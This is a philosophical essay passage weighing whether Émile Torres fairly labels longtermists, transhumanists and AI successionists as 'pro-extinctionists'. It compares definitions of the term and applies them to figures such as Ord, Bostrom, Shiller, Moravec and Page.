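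To learn whether somebody thinks our absence would be an improvement, we therefore have to ask how they rank the two futures that contain posthumans. Neutralists rank them equally. We can't tell how Ord ranks them from his remark that reaching our full potential would probably involve "being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today". Torres concedes in Truthdig that Ord never says our species should then die out.

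Critics also doubt that a few quotations justify Torres's claims about whole movements. Brennan made this complaint about the TESCREAL label, and Vilaça accuses Torres of the fallacy of composition, assuming that what is true of some members is true of the whole group. He adds that Torres's paper on superintelligence relies on only two texts, both by Bostrom, to represent transhumanists.

Vilaça has a personal stake, because Torres linked his work with Lavazza to "digital eugenics". He answers that he and Lavazza want artificial successors only as a last resort, and he is right that this doesn't make them pro-extinctionists under any of the three definitions. But Torres's footnote says that their article "explores" digital eugenics, which is weaker than saying that they endorse it.

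Caring about people in the far future doesn't commit anyone to wanting them to be posthuman. Some longtermists, or at least people who argue as longtermists do, want the future to stay human. *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* starts from the longtermist idea that we should give weight to future lives, and uses it to argue against futures in which our descendants lose their humanness.

Torres could drop the generalization and still make the charge against individuals. The evidence is strong for Shiller and for Moravec when he was younger, but weak for Ord. Someone would have to survey the members of the seven movements to show that the charge holds for "nearly all" of them.

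### Would posthumans leave room for us?

Torres thinks that posthumans would take control for the same reason that humans dominate the planet and gorillas don't. Our survival would then matter as little to them as the white rhino's survival matters to our economy. Since we would also use up valuable resources, posthumans would have good reason to "euthanize us".

The comparison with rhinos gives some reason for hope. Hunters had reduced the southern white rhino to a few dozen animals by the end of the nineteenth century, and there are now many thousands because people decided to protect it. Only two northern white rhinos are left, both female. Neither animal was important to the economy. The fate of each depended on whether enough people cared about it in time and could stop the poachers.

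Torres's example of a neutralist is Ben Goertzel, but Goertzel seems to have hoped that "legacy humans" would have something better than life in pens or as pets. In the headings of *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004), he contrasts an "AI Buddha" with an "AI Big Brother" and proposes a "volition-respecting AI". The blogger marco, in *Dr. Ben Goertzel on consensus-based AIs*, quotes him as hoping for "abundance and benefit for humans as well as AIs". Goertzel doesn't sound indifferent to us, so he is a poor example of neutralism.

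His hopes don't show that we would survive. An AI that respected volition would let people refuse enhancement, but somebody would first have to work out how to build one. Even then, the legacy humans might disappear peacefully. If a tenth of the children in each generation chose to become posthuman, a community that otherwise had just enough births to replace itself would shrink by 10% per generation. A million people would fall below 40,000, the highest estimate of a viable population, after 31 generations.

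Whether we would survive alongside posthumans depends largely on what they are like. If they are callous, Torres is probably right that we wouldn't last. But most longtermists already regard callous machines as a catastrophe and say they want to prevent them. Kind posthumans might keep us around, since supporting 40,000 people would take almost none of their resources.

Torres's best reply is that even kind posthumans might let us die out. A perfectly impartial posthuman might care about our happiness and still agree with Shiller that the same resources would produce more happiness elsewhere. It would then phase us out as gently as it could. So people who hope for posthumans need to say whether they want them to be impartial in this way or especially loyal to us, as a grown daughter is to her parents even when her money could do more good for strangers.

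The Coexistence case assumes that this problem has been solved. If someone likes that future best and is wrong about how long it would last, she has made a bad and possibly disastrous prediction, but that doesn't make her a pro-extinctionist.

### Does indifference amount to support?

Torres writes in Truthdig that neutralism is "essentially indistinguishable from pro-extinctionism in practice". This is true in some situations. If posthumans exist and keeping *Homo sapiens* going requires any resources, someone who gives the species no value has no reason to spend them for the species' sake, and would vote the same way as Shiller.

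But a neutralist may care a great deal about individual humans. If a million unmodified people lived happily on an island, she might not care whether it had any human inhabitants in a thousand years, but she could still refuse to starve the people living there now. An efilist would want them gone even if they burdened no one, and would press a button to eliminate them today.

Before posthumans exist, neutralists and pro-extinctionists can behave in opposite ways. Torres says they regard our species as being as disposable as a placenta, but a placenta is needed until the birth. A neutralist who wants posthumans has good reason to prevent pandemics and nuclear war until they exist, and if they never do, she will have spent her whole life protecting *Homo sapiens*.

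Most people also distinguish between aiming at a result and foreseeing it. A doctor who gives a dying patient strong painkillers may foresee that they will shorten her life but, unlike a poisoner, would be delighted if she recovered. Ord could likewise foresee that transformation will end *Homo sapiens* without aiming at it, in which case the *Aim* definition wouldn't count his view as pro-extinctionist. Torres can reply that we blame people for harms they foresee, as when a factory owner poisons a river to save money. That is a good reason to call the owner reckless, but an owner who would fit a filter if it were free isn't in favor of poisoning rivers.

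The practical effect also depends on what would happen otherwise. Suppose, for illustration, that *Homo sapiens* has a 40% chance of dying out within a thousand years if nobody builds posthumans, and a 30% chance if somebody does, because posthumans would help prevent wars and plagues. Building them would then make terminal extinction less likely. Torres would reverse the numbers. Brennan quotes Torres as writing that technology is "far more likely to cause our extinction" than to save us from the dying Sun. If Torres is right, people who promote posthumans are endangering us, and we should try to stop them whether or not they would mind our dying out.

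### Who counts under which definition?

The table applies the three definitions to *Homo sapiens* and adds a column for neutralism. The last row describes someone who opposes dangerous AI only because it might kill people who are already alive.

| Person or group | Better | Should | Aim | Neutralist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efilists | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, they prefer our absence |
| Shiller | Yes, given better successors | Yes, once we can make them | Recommends it | No, he prefers our near-absence |
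| Moravec | Yes, given machine successors | Yes, in 1989 | Yes, in 1989 | No, at least in 1989 |
| Page | Unclear | Unclear | No evidence | Yes, if Musk's account is right |
| Bostrom | Perhaps, by transformation | No | No | Probably |
| Ord | Perhaps, by transformation | No | No | Unclear |
| Protector of living people | No | No | No | Yes |

The entries for Bostrom and Ord depend on whether a species that has turned into another counts as extinct. Bostrom's view that such a change might be very desirable satisfies *Better* only if we ignore the difference between improving a population and getting rid of it. Neither Bostrom nor Ord claims that *Homo sapiens* should disappear.

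Even Shiller isn't a perfect fit, because the token human communities he allows for might be large enough to prevent terminal extinction.

Most surprisingly, the protector of living people is a neutralist. She may devote her career to stopping AI from killing anyone, but she would have no complaint if the last humans freely chose to have no children and died of old age in a world full of posthumans. This puts her in the same category as Page, as Musk describes him. Musk's Page is shocking because he would accept the death of every living human, and the term "neutralist" doesn't express that.

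### Transformation by consent

Torres applies the label to people who want to change humans as well as to those who want machines to take over. Torres counts Thiel because he wants technology to transform his body, and Elon Musk because his company Neuralink connects brains to computers. In Truthdig, Torres calls merging brains with AI "extinctionism" in an "obvious and undeniable sense", because it leads to a world dominated by posthumans.

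Supporting posthuman transformation is less obviously pro-extinctionist if everyone agrees to the change and every family continues. If Torres is right that evolution will end *Homo sapiens* anyway, a grandmother who hopes her family will still be thriving in ten million years is hoping for a future without our species, but nobody would put her in the same category as the Palm Springs bomber.

Torres can exclude her by setting a time limit. In the same article, Torres says that real humanists oppose any posthumans "replacing or marginalizing our species within the next few centuries or millennia". But if the same change is extinctionism over nine hundred years and harmless over nine hundred thousand, the objection is to its speed. That objection may be sound, since a slow change gives people time to notice mistakes and to refuse, but we can make it without using the word "extinction".

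We can't decide when to use the label by consent alone, because the humans in AI heirs also consent, even though their families end. Someone who hopes for that future wants humans to stop having children and another kind of being to take over, so it is fair to call her "pro-extinctionist", however gentle she is. Someone who hopes for Gradual enhancement wants people to go on having children indefinitely, and we already have the word "transhumanist" for her. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls those who hope for replacement by machines "AI successionists", which is clearer still because it doesn't cover enhancement.

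Torres might worry that milder names would let people escape blame. A brochure could call enhancement consensual even if everyone who refused it lost their job. But then the wrong is what happened to those who refused, and we can condemn it as coercion. Vilaça objects to Torres's use of "eugenics" because the label makes opponents sound reprehensible before anyone has examined their arguments. "Pro-extinctionist" can have the same effect, especially in an article that opens by describing a bombing.

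### Does the charge apply to Torres?

Torres describes themself as an equivalence theorist, with some qualifications. On an equivalence view, Childless contains nothing bad, because nobody suffers or dies early and the empty world afterwards doesn't count against it.

Torres considers a superintelligence that convinces everyone to stop having children. If it used good arguments and coerced nobody, Torres thinks equivalence theorists would presumably have no objection. If conscious machines then carried on with science and friendship, the result would be much like having AI heirs. An equivalence theorist seems to have no reason to object to that either, since adding happy machines to an empty world harms no human. So if everyone really consents, Torres seems committed to accepting the future that gentle successionists want.

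This doesn't make Torres a pro-extinctionist under *Better*, *Should* or *Aim*. But a pure equivalence view implies neutralism about the species, so if neutralism is pro-extinctionism in practice, a pure equivalence view is too.

Torres could reply by pointing to the qualifications they place on the equivalence view. They are also sympathetic to a further-loss view that they call humanism, and write in Truthdig that they value our species and believe it should survive and flourish. That would give Torres a reason to object to AI heirs, but it would also mean that something is lost in Childless, even though everyone chose it. Torres can accept this, but then voluntary extinction is at least somewhat bad, and the equivalence view doesn't fully explain why extinction is bad.

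Torres can instead appeal to what happens in practice. Equivalence theorists aren't building superintelligence, and on the likely routes to a posthuman world, people who never agreed to it would suffer or die. Torres also thinks that knowing the end was near could cause a special despair, because we could no longer comfort each other by saying that it isn't the end of the world. These are strong reasons to oppose a race towards superintelligence, but they would be just as strong if every builder sincerely loved *Homo sapiens*, so they don't support accusing the builders of not caring about our species.

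The same problem arises with the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement. Torres urges readers to oppose pro-extinctionism "in all its forms". Yet if the movement persuaded everyone and nobody suffered, nothing about its success would be bad on the equivalence view. Torres could still think the members are wrong to believe that a world without us is better, but that disagreement gives Torres no reason to fear that they will succeed.

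### Without the word "extinction"

We could try to settle the dispute by banning the word and asking people which of these claims they accept:

- Nobody may kill people, or force them to stop having children, to make room for successors.
- Members of *Homo sapiens* should still exist in a thousand years, whoever else exists by then.
- It would be a great loss if everyone freely chose to have no children and nothing followed us.
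- Nobody should build beings that could displace us unless the rest of us have agreed to it.

Torres, Shiller and the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement would accept the ban on killing and force. Efilists who endorse murder would reject it. Yudkowsky would apparently make an exception in circumstances he doesn't think we are in, and Page would too if Musk remembers their conversation correctly. This disagreement is the most urgent because it concerns people who are alive today.

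Torres and Shiller disagree about whether our species should still exist in a thousand years. Finneron-Burns, who wants humanity to keep its human bodies, would presumably say it should. Bostrom has no obvious reason to agree if posthumans are doing well, and the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement says it should not.

The people Torres accuses of favoring extinction are more troubled than Torres by the prospect of universal childlessness leaving a world with nobody in it. Many longtermists think this loss would be among the worst things that could happen, while Torres mostly disagrees. Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage wrote in 2013 that the worst thing about human extinction would be the absence of future generations, which they considered worse than billions of painful deaths.

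Brennan argues that Torres and the TESCREAL movements disagree only about what utopia should look like. That fits the claims about the species and about childlessness fairly well, but not the demand for agreement, since two people can want the same utopia and still disagree about whether a few companies may build it without asking anyone.

Banning the word "extinction" isn't quite enough, because "human" causes the same problem. Vox quotes Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, as wanting AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing". An issue of the effective accelerationists' newsletter, which Torres quotes in Truthdig, also lists human flourishing among its core values, while another issue says the movement "isn't human-centric". To know whether the accelerationists agree with him, Carson would have to ask them whether the flourishing humans could be machines.
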